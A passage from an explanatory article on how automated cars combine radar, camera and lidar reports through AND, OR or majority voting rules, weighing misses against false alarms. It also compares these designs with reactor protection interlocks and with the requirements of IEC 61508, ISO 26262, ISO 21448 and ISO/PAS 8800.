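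The result depends heavily on how much harm slowing down prevents. If it prevents less than about half of the harm, the camera alone does better at a ratio of 3,000. This could easily happen with a standing pedestrian, because a radar that missed the person once will probably miss them again a second later. Engineers would have to measure how often the second sensor confirms a real danger in time, for each type of danger.

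The car could also warn the driver after a single report, which is even less disruptive than slowing down. But a driver who hears 150 false warnings for each real one will soon ignore them, and the error rates above would produce more than 2,000 for each real one. A useful warning therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate than these sensors have, perhaps achieved by requiring detections in several frames.

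### Changing the rule with speed or weather

The harm from each error changes during a journey, so a fixed rule is often a compromise. At 30 km/h, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 12.5 metres before braking, compared with 50 metres at 120 km/h. A needless stop is therefore much less dangerous in slow traffic, which favours acting on a single sensor's report.

The choice also depends on how common the danger is. If pedestrians are ten times rarer on a motorway than in the running example, each report is weaker evidence that someone is there. If the car can only brake hard or carry on at the same speed, it should then brake for the camera alone only when a miss is at least as bad as about 10,100 false alarms, up from 1,010.

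Weather has a different effect because it changes how well the sensors themselves work. With the earlier figures for clear weather and heavy rain, the two rules miss the following shares of dangers.

| Weather | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4% | 0.03% |
| Heavy rain | 31% | 2.5% |

An AND rule that is tolerable in clear weather would miss almost a third of dangers in heavy rain. Switching to OR when it rains would prevent most of these misses, but the system would still miss 2.5% of dangers, more than 80 times the clear-weather figure, and the sensors may also raise more false alarms in rain. Werling and colleagues avoid the problem in their example, a traffic-jam system that makes the driver take over when it rains. A car without a driver can instead slow down or stop somewhere safe.

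Reactors have long used such conditions. At low power, NuScale's protection system shuts down the reactor if power rises above a low limit. Above about 15% of full power, the operator may manually switch to a higher limit, but the system restores the low limit automatically if power falls again.

A car maker could copy this asymmetry by making the cautious rule the default and relaxing it only while there is good evidence of clear weather. Otherwise, a broken rain sensor could make the car apply its clear-weather rule in a downpour. Any sensor that selects the rule is part of the safety system, so it needs the same protection against faults as the sensors that vote. NuScale uses two interlocks around the 15% mark so that a single failure can't defeat the switch.

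### Limiting a sensor's veto

An AND rule rejects one sensor's detection if the other sensor doesn't report the object. This is reasonable only if the other sensor would almost certainly have detected a real object. Cassel and colleagues propose making each sensor responsible for a defined part of the information and using "contracts" that adapt to different conditions. In a voting system, such a contract could state when a sensor's failure to report an object counts as a vote against it.

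Suppose a radar detects 99% of moving cars within 80 metres but only 40% of pedestrians who are standing still. If the camera reports a moving car 50 metres ahead and the radar detects nothing, that is a good reason to doubt the camera. If the camera reports a standing pedestrian, a missing radar detection is almost irrelevant. The car should therefore use an AND rule for moving cars, which requires both sensors to detect the object, and rely on the camera alone for standing pedestrians.

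This rule has a weakness, because the camera's classification of an object also determines whether the radar has a veto. If the camera misclassifies a poster as a standing pedestrian, the radar can't stop the car from braking. If it misclassifies a pedestrian as something the radar should detect, the radar can wrongly block braking. Limits based on distance and direction are safer in this respect, because they don't depend on the camera's classification.

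### What the standards require of redundancy

Safety standards limit how often a system may fail and specify how carefully engineers must develop it, but they let the designer choose between AND, OR and a majority vote.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). It sets one group of limits for protection that the machine needs at most once a year, and another for protection needed more often or continuously.

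| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

With the fault rates used earlier, a single channel falls in the range for SIL 2. An OR pair seems to reach SIL 4 if the engineers ignore common causes, but only SIL 3 if 5% of faults are common to both channels. Higher levels also require more rigorous development methods, so meeting the numerical target isn't enough.

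ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for electronic and software faults, defines automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D. Engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it, then look up the level in a table rather than calculating it from a failure rate. The partly blocked lane is rated ASIL B, the second lowest level, even though the calculation allows only one failure in 2 million encounters.

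Braking too late and braking needlessly are separate hazards in this process, each with its own requirement and level. Letting one channel trigger braking, instead of requiring two, makes the late-braking requirement easier to meet and the needless-braking requirement harder. The standard has no common unit for comparing them. Werling and colleagues prefer to add up the expected injuries from all hazards and compare the total with that for human driving, much as the reactor owners added up core-melt risk.

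ISO 26262 also takes the specification as given. If nobody has specified that the car should slow down for potholes, hitting one at full speed is not a malfunction. The standard calls for engineers to correct every error they find, which doesn't suit perception because no camera system detects every pedestrian within 50 metres, however long its engineers work on it.

ISO 21448 covers these performance limits, such as a working radar failing to detect a standing pedestrian. A radar stuck at "clear" because of a broken transmitter falls under ISO 26262 instead. A majority vote protects against both, which is a good reason to analyse them together, as BMW does.

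The division works better when a driver is watching the road. In a lane-keeping system, a simple limit on steering force prevents sudden swerves that the driver couldn't correct. The driver can correct slower drifting, so one failure per 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and engineers can verify that rate with ordinary road tests. Without an attentive driver, the permitted failure rate is far too low to test directly. ISO 21448 then suggests dividing the vehicle's target among its components, but Werling and colleagues complain that the standard is vague about how to do this.

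ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for machine learning, with more attention to training data and software tools. It assumes that engineers have already set a target error rate for each component. That target depends on the voting rule, so a neural network could easily meet it under one rule and fall far short under another. If two independent channels together may miss one danger in a million, each may miss one in 1,000 under OR but only one in 2 million under AND.

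### BMW's objection to ISO 26262

ISO 26262 lets engineers split a demanding requirement between redundant channels and develop each channel to a lower integrity level. For example, two ASIL B channels can together meet an ASIL D requirement. This can save a lot of work, but the channels must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to meet the original requirement by itself.

The second condition makes sense for faults. If either of two brake controllers can stop the car, a software error in one does no harm as long as the other works. But BMW's radar, camera and lidar each miss some obstacles even without a fault. None can meet the requirement alone, so BMW has to develop all three to the original level.

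Werling and colleagues object that a software error in one channel can't cause or prevent braking by itself, because the other two can outvote it. They argue that the channels could therefore have a lower level, and that the standard gives no credit for a design that reduces the effect of errors.

The pedestrian example partly supports both sides. With three working sensors, the vote misses about 1 pedestrian in 90,000. If a software error disables the best sensor, the other two must both detect the pedestrian, and the miss rate rises to about 1 in 200. The vote still detects most pedestrians, but it misses about 450 times as many as before, so the standard is right not to treat the remaining channels as a full replacement.

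How much this matters depends on how often such an error occurs. If it disables the best sensor in 1 of 10,000 encounters, independently of the other sensors' misses, it raises the vote's overall miss rate by less than 5%, so developing every channel to the full level brings little benefit. If the error occurs in 1 of 100 encounters, the miss rate is more than five times as high.

Werling and colleagues suggest that engineers could check both conditions by numerically analysing how software errors and performance limits interact. Their objection concerns the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, and they suggest that a revision could state the necessary assumptions. Such an analysis needs a software error rate, which is difficult to find. They acknowledge that engineers have no broadly accepted statistical method for showing how reliable software is, which is why the standards prescribe development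 methods for it instead of measuring its failures.
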